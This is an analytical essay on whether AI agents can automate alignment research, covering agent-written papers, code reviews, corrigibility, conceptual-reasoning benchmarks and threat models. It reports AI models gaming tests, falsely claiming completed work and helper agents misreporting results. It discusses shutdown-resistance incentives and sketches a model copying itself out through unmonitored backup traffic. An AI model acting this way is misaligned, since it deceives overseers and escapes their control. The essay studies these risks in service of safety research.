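Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. But the TabPFN paper shows why honest reporting isn't enough. An agent could test a model for six possible signs of deception, truthfully report finding none, and still be wrong to conclude that the model has no signs of deception.

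### How far to trust two case studies

To check whether OpenClaw was holding the agents back, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen method properly or write the paper. It did use a real dataset that had changed over time or place, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise, Kirgis and colleagues report much the same failures, including weak experiments and no novel contribution. They give no score from the original authors for this run, so it is weaker evidence than the two reviews.

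Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They have released the reviews and most of the other materials.

The test may also have been too hard in some ways. The original researchers had months, and many human researchers would fail to write a NeurIPS paper in six days. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative conclusion. The OpenClaw bug also forced that agent to restart 14 times, and it lost some context each time. Still, the main criticisms were about the choice of data and the reasoning, which more time or compute would not obviously have fixed.

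Stronger models might do better. In earlier trial runs, Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers without extended reasoning, so better thinking does improve their quality. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research, but they plan to run newer models on more papers.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the reviewer

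Software offers a larger sample of work that both programs and people have judged. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the submissions by hand and found none ready to use.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the sample is weak evidence of how often passing code is unusable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work correctly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each of the 18 tasks, so the agent's work would still have been useful.

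METR has since run a bigger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), in which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects' code. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written a change. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

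Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when the tests did.

METR warns that the improvement from none of 15 to about half comes from two studies that are not strictly comparable. The tasks in the second were much easier, and the maintainers were asked to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the first. Weak evidence also suggests that the models' scores with maintainers were rising more slowly than their scores on the tests, but the difference was no longer significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

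METR doesn't think these results show a basic limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets to revise a change after review. Many of the objections were about style or project standards, which better instructions might fix. The objections to the two research papers were more serious because they were about whether the experiments supported the conclusions, and the agents in that study had received plenty of feedback.

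### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

This is a claim about delegated tasks, and agents often needed help even with those. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's reported success rates for its agents therefore include a lot of human steering. If agents succeed on 35% of tasks of this length, as in the figures discussed earlier, they succeed without help on fewer than 18%. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, so the agents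 might have completed more tasks without help if people had left them alone.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded, and counted only tasks where it could find a clear outcome. This probably leaves out much of the open-ended work. OpenAI also found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, although researchers were using agents for more kinds of work than in January.

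### Do abilities rise together?

The best statistical argument for carry-over is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For *n* models, it is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

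Across more than a dozen benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. For comparison, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on coding and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on mathematics. Four models differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

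These correlations are high partly because models have improved at almost everything over time. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, and Epoch AI notes that including models from such different years raises the correlations. They are therefore a poor guide to whether the better coder of two current models is also the better researcher. They also can't directly show how models do on work that isn't scored, because every benchmark in the analysis produces a score.

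Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why benchmark scores rise together and attributes about half of their variation to a single underlying factor. A second, much weaker factor mostly separated Anthropic's models, which were relatively good at using computers and carrying out long tasks, from models that were better at vision and advanced mathematics.

The post describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one basic ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world. The post treats the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional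 at mathematics.

Which explanation is right matters a lot for alignment research. If the deep explanation is right, more training on code would also improve an agent's judgement about evidence. If the contingent explanation is right, developers would have to train that judgement separately, and they have no reliable way to grade it on the hardest tasks.

Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models haven't been trained on. TASTE, the benchmark of safety research proposals, comes fairly close. Two frontier models scored near chance on it, which slightly favours the contingent explanation, though the scores are very uncertain.

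### Training on tasks that programs can check

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects broader training to solve much of this problem. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, with the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text and didn't generalise well. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and gained abilities it hadn't been trained for. For instance, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern.

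Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is developing in the same way. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He says the aim is for models to generalise, not to teach them every skill separately.

Amodei told Patel that he was almost certain there was a reliable path to tasks that are hard to verify, such as making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing method CRISPR. His small remaining doubt was about these tasks. Patel objected that this emphasis on verification suggested he doubted that models generalise. Amodei replied that generalisation was why he was almost sure, because Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". If he is wrong, he expects models to master everything that can be verified but only part of the rest. He gave no measurements in the interview, so it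 is hard to tell how much generalisation Anthropic has seen or on which tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues think that direct training is a simpler explanation for some of the apparent generalisation. Writing, which people often cite as a fuzzy task that models have learned to do well, is one example. People can usually tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models directly on human judgements of similar work. On this account, progress in writing is weak evidence of how models will do on tasks where human judgement is unreliable.

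Developers could instead train on a related task that is easier to grade, which Bowkis and colleagues call a training proxy. Suppose they want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can check each prediction. An agent that does this well may have learned what makes models lie. But if a model can pass the existing tests while being dishonest, the agent may only have learned to predict which models pass. Someone would have to judge the experiments the agent designs to find out which it learned, and the developers chose the proxy because they couldn't judge such experiments reliably.

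Generalisation may still work even if nobody can confirm it. Bowkis and colleagues propose either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or getting better at judging the real task. They also suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or on finished research too recent for a model to have seen. Shadow evaluations are close to the second kind of experiment, although each takes days of an expert's time.

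Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that models behave worse when tasks get harder. They take two figures from system cards, the safety reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with new models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The rates come from different tests of different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible.

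The figures matter for open-ended research because some research questions have no good answer, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A claim to have solved an impossible coding task is easy to catch because it must be false, but a false claim to have found a way to detect deception would be much harder. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did not falsely claim success when their methods failed, perhaps because they could write a paper about a negative result instead.

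### The prediction about ability

The shadow evaluations are a good test of whether skill at interpretability carries over, because the two questions were close to interpretability. Both required the agents to work with a model's internals, and one came directly from AI safety research. The agents' practical skills from the circuit studies carried over almost completely. They had much more trouble deciding what a result meant, which had also been a weakness in the circuit studies. Success at the parts of interpretability that a program can score would have been a poor predictor of how these two papers turned out.

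The comparison with Anthropic's second study, which also used Opus 4.8, suggests that having a score made a large difference. The ten alignment failures were easier in some ways because they had known fixes, but the agents could also quickly see from the score whether a method had worked. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to judge this from written reviews, and they kept improving papers they should have abandoned.

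As of mid-2026, the prediction about ability looks right for engineering but, on thin evidence, wrong for research judgement. The result for judgement could change quickly. Nguyen and Africa easily saw what was wrong with the papers, so developers could train agents on verdicts like theirs, much as they did with writing. If agents then produce good papers, that will be real progress on research that experts can judge, but it will be little evidence of how well agents do research that experts can't judge.

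## Conceptual alignment research

Nguyen and Africa could say what was wrong with the agents' papers because the papers reported experiments. Alignment researchers also ask questions that no experiment can settle yet, such as what it would mean for a powerful AI system to be safe, or whether a plan for building one has a hidden flaw. Work on corrigibility, the aim that an AI system accept correction or shutdown, is an example.

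### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why a capable system might resist correction by default. A system will usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal. This is true even if it understands that they intended a different goal.

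They study a small version of the problem. An agent acts once, sees whether its developers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It tries to maximise its expected utility, a number for how well things turn out by its own goals. The developers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

- shuts down when someone presses the button
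- doesn't try to prevent the press
- doesn't try to cause it
- builds other systems only if they obey the button too
- otherwise does its normal work

Simply switching from U_N to U_S when someone presses the button doesn't work. If shutting down is worth less to the agent than carrying on, the agent has a reason to block the button. If shutting down is worth more, the agent might misbehave on purpose so that people press it.

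Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapted from a method by Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, adds a compensation term, f:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁), if someone does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action and E is an expected value. Suppose the agent expects 100 from carrying on and 5 from shutting down. The compensation is 95, which makes shutting down worth 100 too. An action that raised the value of carrying on to 1,000 would raise the compensation to 995. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will shut down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any value, however small, just to make a press more or less likely.

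### The flaws they found by reasoning

They then imagine the agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, which takes slightly more work. With invented numbers, its options look like this:

| | Machines that stop | Machines that keep going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U_N, if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
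| U_S, if someone does | 10 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, f | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total, if someone presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the machines that keep going, because this saves one unit of effort. Making the shutdown outcome worse wouldn't change the choice, since the compensation would grow by the same amount.

The other flaw is less obvious. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely.

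This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. They consider the machinery problem harder, because it comes from the compensation itself. They conclude that no proposal so far meets all five conditions.

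### What a grader could have scored

Suppose a laboratory had asked an agent to design a corrigible utility function before anyone knew about these flaws, and had graded the answer automatically. A program could have simulated thousands of situations with a shutdown button, checking that an agent with that utility function shuts down when the button is pressed and never gives anything up to change the chance of a press. Utility indifference would have passed every time, and a proof checker could have confirmed the theorems.

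The program could have detected the machinery problem if its simulations had included agents that build other machines. A careful designer might have included such agents, since Soares and colleagues had listed obedient successors as a condition.

The arm would have been harder to catch because it doesn't fit the researchers' formal description of a manipulative action, which is one that gives up some normal utility to change the chance of a press. By the agent's own calculation, the arm raises normal utility from 5 to 10, so a grader based on that description would have approved it. The researchers knew their description was incomplete, but they had to think of the arm to see what it left out.

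A grader could test for the arm now, but it still couldn't determine whether the five conditions are the right ones. Two of them conflict, because an agent that does exactly its normal work until someone presses the button won't devote any resources to keeping its successors obedient. Someone has to decide how much it should devote. An unlimited amount is a bad answer, since the agent might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Developers can use a simulation to see what each answer leads to, but it can't determine which one they should want.

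The example is also somewhat encouraging for people who hope to automate this work, because checking it takes only a few lines of arithmetic, even though thinking of the arm took insight. An agent that found such flaws would be useful even if nobody could grade the rest of its work.

### Three ways of checking research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved, as in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures. In ordinary empirical science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data, and what it predicts. This work may have no single score, but new experiments keep exposing bad ideas. He groups mathematics with empirical science because people are good at checking proofs.

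He calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods help much in judging it, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing. Philosophy is his main example. In alignment, he includes formalising vague concepts, criticising approaches that nobody can test yet, and identifying threat models. The definition depends on how people can evaluate the work, not how much thought it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it wouldn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

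By this definition, the theorems about utility indifference are ordinary mathematics, and choosing the conditions is conceptual research. Carlsmith classes analyzing circuits in language models as empirical research. He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research because people have a good record of judging science. He is less optimistic about conceptual research because disagreements in philosophy can last for centuries. However, philosophers agree more often about whether a piece of work is good than about whether its conclusion is true.

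People can make up for weak checks on a piece of research by looking at how it was produced. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a suspect who was far better at inventing stories. A researcher reading a colleague's argument can usually assume that the colleague was trying to get it right. That assumption is less safe with an AI trained to win approval.

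### Using experiments to improve the judging

Under Carlsmith's plan for conceptual research, laboratories would first automate empirical alignment research, where experiments can expose mistakes. They would then use huge amounts of this automated research to develop and test better ways of judging conceptual work.

Many of the tests he suggests use questions whose answers the researchers know but the AI or its human judges don't. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, to learn how far to trust it on problems too hard to check.

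Interpretability is another part of the plan. If researchers could tell from a model's internals what it was trying to do, they would have some reason to trust work they couldn't evaluate directly. Carlsmith isn't sure how much a large amount of automated interpretability research would help, but thinks it could plausibly help "quite a lot".

An agent can run an experiment on how people judge philosophy without being good at philosophy, so the plan isn't circular. But it only works if the results carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Carlsmith acknowledges that these experiments are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, and that even the best methods might not help much. The results could also be misleading if a model deliberately behaved differently during tests.

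Planted mistakes are also limited to those someone has thought of. A method could be excellent at finding them and still miss a flaw like the arm. It would be better to use flaws that people discover after a model's training has ended, much as Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers, though there may be few such flaws.

### Does ordinary science already need conceptual research?

One commenter on the essay objected that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter gave the example of looking up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found figures of about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others. The commenter believes that the shorter figure measures how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between the cells. On this account, the people who reported it assumed that the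 chemical clears mainly by reabsorption, but most of it drifts away.

Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements and get the same two numbers. To resolve the conflict, a person has to suspect that one experiment isn't measuring what the experimenters think it is. The commenter concluded that training an AI on experimental feedback may not be enough to make it a good scientist, and that companies that want AI scientists will have to make them better at conceptual thinking.

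Carlsmith replied that this is conceptual thinking but not conceptual research in his sense, because once someone suggests the explanation, others can probably test it. He agreed that companies will have an incentive to improve such thinking, but said this would still leave the parts of alignment that look more like philosophy, where suggestions are hard to test.

The commenter accepted the definition, and Carlsmith's distinction still holds. But the objection weakens his first step, because an agent can't automate empirical research well if it doesn't notice when a measurement doesn't mean what it seems to. Interpretability has had the same problem, as with the high-scoring neuron labels that Huang and colleagues found inaccurate. An agent that regularly noticed such problems would be showing some of the skill that conceptual research needs, but the agents in the shadow evaluations showed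 little of it.

### Checking for missing insights

The same commenter argued that being able to test a suggestion doesn't solve the problem. A researcher can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but can't verify that nothing is missing when the AI says the paper looks fine. The commenter said that current AIs sometimes praise a model of some phenomenon without mentioning that it rests on a basic confusion.

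A second commenter suggested settling for less than a complete check. An AI might reliably raise the considerations it already knows about, or miss important ones only slightly more often than human researchers do. The first commenter replied that the plan would still rest on an assumption nobody could verify.

Carlsmith answered that, unless the AI is deliberately withholding ideas, other fields have much the same problem. A company that asks an AI for a more efficient network design can't be sure that the AI has suggested the best one either. He was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than other research, and didn't think this was one. The commenter roughly agreed, but added that if current training doesn't make AI systems good at conceptual work, it won't make them very good at ordinary science. Developers might then need quite different methods, which could invalidate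 other assumptions about how automation will go.

They ended up fairly close on whether the problem is unique to alignment, but didn't resolve how much it matters there. A company that overlooks a better network design loses some efficiency, but a laboratory that overlooks a flaw in its shutdown system might not get another chance. Carlsmith's essay makes a similar point about the stakes. In reply to another comment, he also said it was very possible that research on making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

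Researchers can partly measure how often an AI misses flaws in proposals. If it finds the known flaws in 45 of 50 test proposals, for example, they can expect it to find about 90% of similar flaws in similar proposals. They learn much less about how well it finds kinds of flaws that no one has discovered.

### Tests of conceptual reasoning

Researchers have begun to measure how well models reason about conceptual questions, but there is little evidence, and much of it comes from one small group. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions on Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence of what a similar agent, or someone predicting the agent, has done.

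In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box, or that box plus another containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence of what was predicted, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the box.

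A program can grade whether a model knows what each theory recommends, but not which theory is right. According to Epoch AI, DTBench, a newer test written mostly by Oesterheld, therefore scores only its 407 questions with correct answers and leaves out another 130 about a model's attitudes. Random guessing would get 40%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so the scored part is nearly saturated. This kind of reasoning does come up in alignment research, since Soares and colleagues compare the agent that builds the arm to evidential decision theory. But a model that knows what a theory recommends may not be able to invent a case that exposes a problem with it.

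Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, test a skill closer to peer review. They have models rate objections to a position, then compare these ratings with experts' ratings. They reason that experts can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion.

One position in the dataset is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because a statement about what someone believes is still factual. The real problem is the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they should. Claude Opus 4 gave the objection 0.9 and praised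 its insight.

The experts agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the best model of the time, GPT-5. On the 209 objections that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, his ratings differed from hers by 0.139 on a combined measure, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Six experts also rated some or all of a set of 52 objections, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Their final ratings were within about 0.07 of the group's average, and only three large disagreements remained. This is good evidence that careful readers can agree about arguments, but weaker evidence that they are right, because most of the raters belonged to the same small research group.

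### Has training on other subjects helped?

In the 2025 tests, more capable models generally judged arguments better. But versions with extra "thinking", which developers train mainly on mathematics and code, did about as well as versions without it. Cooper and colleagues guess that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. If they're right, that counts against Amodei's claim that training on verifiable tasks generalises well to others. However, the versions without extra thinking also wrote out their reasoning before giving a rating, so the comparison shows only that the extra thinking didn't help much.

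Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into one score. A larger version of the arguments dataset counts for 60%, DTBench for 20%, and a consistency test for the other 20%. The consistency test checks, for instance, that a model doesn't consider "A and B" more likely than A alone.

According to Epoch AI, a model's score on the arguments dataset is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Human ratings are noisy, so the researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Top scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected the arguments test to start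 saturating in about a year.

This is faster progress than one would expect if models trained mostly on other things couldn't learn conceptual reasoning at all. But a model that is better at other tasks isn't always better at conceptual reasoning. Fable 5 beats Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but not on this index. Opus 5's near-chance score on TASTE is also tentative evidence that a model can be good at judging written arguments but not research plans.

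The index also measures only how well models judge objections that someone else wrote. The researchers have a way to score objections that models write themselves, but haven't added it to the index. A model could therefore score very well and still fail to come up with the arm. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* says that only a small minority of the earlier dataset's entries were about the subjects the group cared about most, such as AI safety and decision theory.

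Other groups have started testing related skills. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a moral principle to a situation step by step. They note that most evaluations of moral reasoning instead measure whether a model's values match people's.

### Training a judge of arguments

Expert ratings can also serve as training data. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on a few hundred rated objections. The training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8 at ranking new objections.

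Before training, Qwen often gave high scores to bad objections written by other models. In one test set, it gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written objections that experts considered almost worthless, compared with 10% of equally bad human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the objections, so Qwen hadn't just learned to recognise a style.

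The researchers suggest using such judges to train models to write better arguments. They expect the models to find ways to exploit the judge, as Anthropic's agents did with their scores. There are no correct labels to check against, so the researchers would have to ask the experts again, and the experts might also find the new arguments convincing.

### What interpretability can contribute

None of these tests includes interpretability tasks, so they don't show whether agents that do well at interpretability also do well at conceptual research. A high score for writing labels or finding circuits would be very little evidence of conceptual ability. Carrying out a whole interpretability study well would be some direct evidence, because the agent would have to notice when an experiment wasn't measuring what it seemed to.

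For now, the stronger connection is through Carlsmith's second step. Suppose an agent proposes utility indifference and doesn't mention the arm. A good interpretability tool might reveal that the agent knows about this flaw and is hiding it, but if the agent has never thought of the arm, there may be nothing in its internals to find.

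## Threat models and overall safety assessments

A missing insight like the arm can also spoil a threat model. Suppose an agent writes a threat model for a new coding model that will work on a laboratory's own computers. The agent suggests that the model could copy itself to an outside server during the nightly backup, because the monitoring software ignores backup traffic. The staff can check parts of this by looking at the software's settings and by testing in a sealed copy of the network whether the model has the necessary skills.

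Researchers can't check whether the model would act on a real opportunity, because a safe test has to remove that opportunity, and a model that notices may behave differently. Waiting doesn't settle the question either. If the laboratory starts monitoring its backups and nothing happens, the threat model may have been wrong or the fix may have worked. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that a single outcome is consistent with many underlying probabilities. A year without an incident is the likely result whether the yearly risk is 1% or 20%.

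Checking that a list of threats is complete is even harder. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that safety engineers can't verify completeness before a product is in use, because only incidents reveal new kinds of failure, often years later. He also expects five experienced engineers to produce five different analyses of the same system, none of them wrong.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other dangerous industries. Analysts go through a system's control actions one at a time and ask how each could lead to harm. This makes them less likely to miss a hazard, but they still have to describe the system correctly, including the abilities of a model that nobody has used yet.

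### How AI threat models compare with experts'

In ordinary software, researchers can plant vulnerabilities and check how many a threat model covers. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two deliberately insecure applications with a total of 70 known vulnerabilities. Their own GPT-5-based tool, given only diagrams and documentation, listed threats that covered 65 of them in its best configuration. A standard Microsoft tool covered 39. The score didn't penalise irrelevant threats, and the study didn't include human analysts.

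So a model can find familiar kinds of weakness from a description alone. The same test wouldn't work for the most worrying threats from advanced AI, because researchers can't plant a strategy that only a more capable model would think of.

Comparisons with human experts are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 AI-written threat models of two systems that use biometric authentication with ones written by novices and experts. The AI versions somewhat resembled the human ones but did poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three language models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models lacked the depth and reliability of experts, but they found plausible threats that were missing from the list. Scoring against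 such a list can therefore count good answers as wrong, as with the published circuits.

Grading an answer by its similarity to an expert's can also count a bad answer as right. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models write hazard worksheets for an industrial process from its piping diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios were valid. These were older models, including GPT-4o, but a newer model could also imitate the look of an expert analysis. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* reported more encouraging results from applying ChatGPT to car braking and electricity management. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but potentially better than human experts when people designed the process carefully.

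Very little of this work is about the risks of AI systems themselves. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had language models apply STPA to the AI safety tool they were running in. A pair of Claude models recovered 18 of 21 principles for how the tool should write its analyses and all eight for how people should govern it. A weaker pair recovered 12 and three. But the researchers had written the principles themselves, and a program checked for them by matching words, so the scores don't show how the analysis compares with an independent expert's.

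The closest comparison between an AI model and experts is about misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how AI could help criminals and spies attack computer systems. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change these factors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same while playing five different experts.

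Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences grow when the factors are multiplied, since three factors that are each half as large make the total an eighth as large. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times Claude's.

Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, but Claude sometimes wrongly gave a more capable AI a lower risk than a weaker one, even though the prompt said the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

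Lorenz and Fritz use such tests systematically. They reason that any reliable estimator must do well on similar questions with known answers and must respond to relevant evidence. They asked panels of simulated experts to predict how well various AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The frontier models' predictions correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98, but became useless when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that passing these tests makes the estimates more credible but can't prove that they are right about real attackers.

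Agreement with experts isn't proof either, because experts can disagree with each other. In an earlier study, since reproduced, two panels of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel, so it was far from the other.

None of these studies compared an AI's account of how a misaligned model could cause harm with experts' accounts. In the misuse study, people chose the scenarios and the steps of each attack, and Claude only supplied numbers. The evidence that AI can do the more inventive part of threat modelling comes from ordinary software and engineering.

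### What an interpretability result leaves open

A laboratory deciding whether to use a new model has to combine its threat models with many other kinds of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment. They describe it as an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). The estimate should be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred models with an estimated 1% risk of scheming really is scheming.

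Bowkis and colleagues imagine a programme in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. If the assessment is favourable enough, the new agents help to assess their own successors. The paper assumes that the first agents aren't scheming, and argues that the programme could still approve a dangerous model by honest mistake. Besides steering the research, people or agents have to judge how relevant each result is to the model's real alignment, and how much evidence the results provide together. Both judgements are hard to supervise.

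Good interpretability work doesn't remove the need for either judgement. Suppose an agent trains a probe, the kind of classifier that Anthropic's agent used in the weak-to-strong study, on a model organism that lies about certain facts. The probe catches 95% of the lies in new conversations. When the agent changes the activations that the probe reads, the model stops lying, so the probe seems to have found something that affects whether the model lies. The agent then runs the probe on the laboratory's new model, and the probe detects nothing.

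Even if every step is correct and another agent can rerun all of it, the probe was trained on a model that people had trained to state falsehoods. A scheming model might mislead people by leaving things out, or might represent deception differently. The 95% figure doesn't measure how reassuring it is when the probe detects no deception, so someone has to judge that.

Now suppose the new model also passes a behavioural honesty test and an automated audit. If the researchers developed all three methods on similar model organisms, all three might miss the same kind of deception. The second judgement is whether to count the three results as three pieces of evidence or as something closer to one. An agent's excellent record of building probes would be good evidence that the probe works as described, but much weaker evidence that the agent can make either judgement.

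### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a model safe but all rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. Invented numbers can illustrate how much the shared theory can matter. Suppose a safe model would pass each of ten studies with probability 0.9, and a scheming model with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the two possibilities are equally likely before the studies, and that the model passes all ten.

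If the studies are independent, each pass makes safety three times more likely relative to scheming:

(0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049

The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 59,000.

But suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, in which case a scheming model would also pass each one with probability 0.9. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is:

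0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0697

For a safe model it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.3487. The chance of scheming is therefore 0.0697 / (0.0697 + 0.3487), or about 1 in 6.

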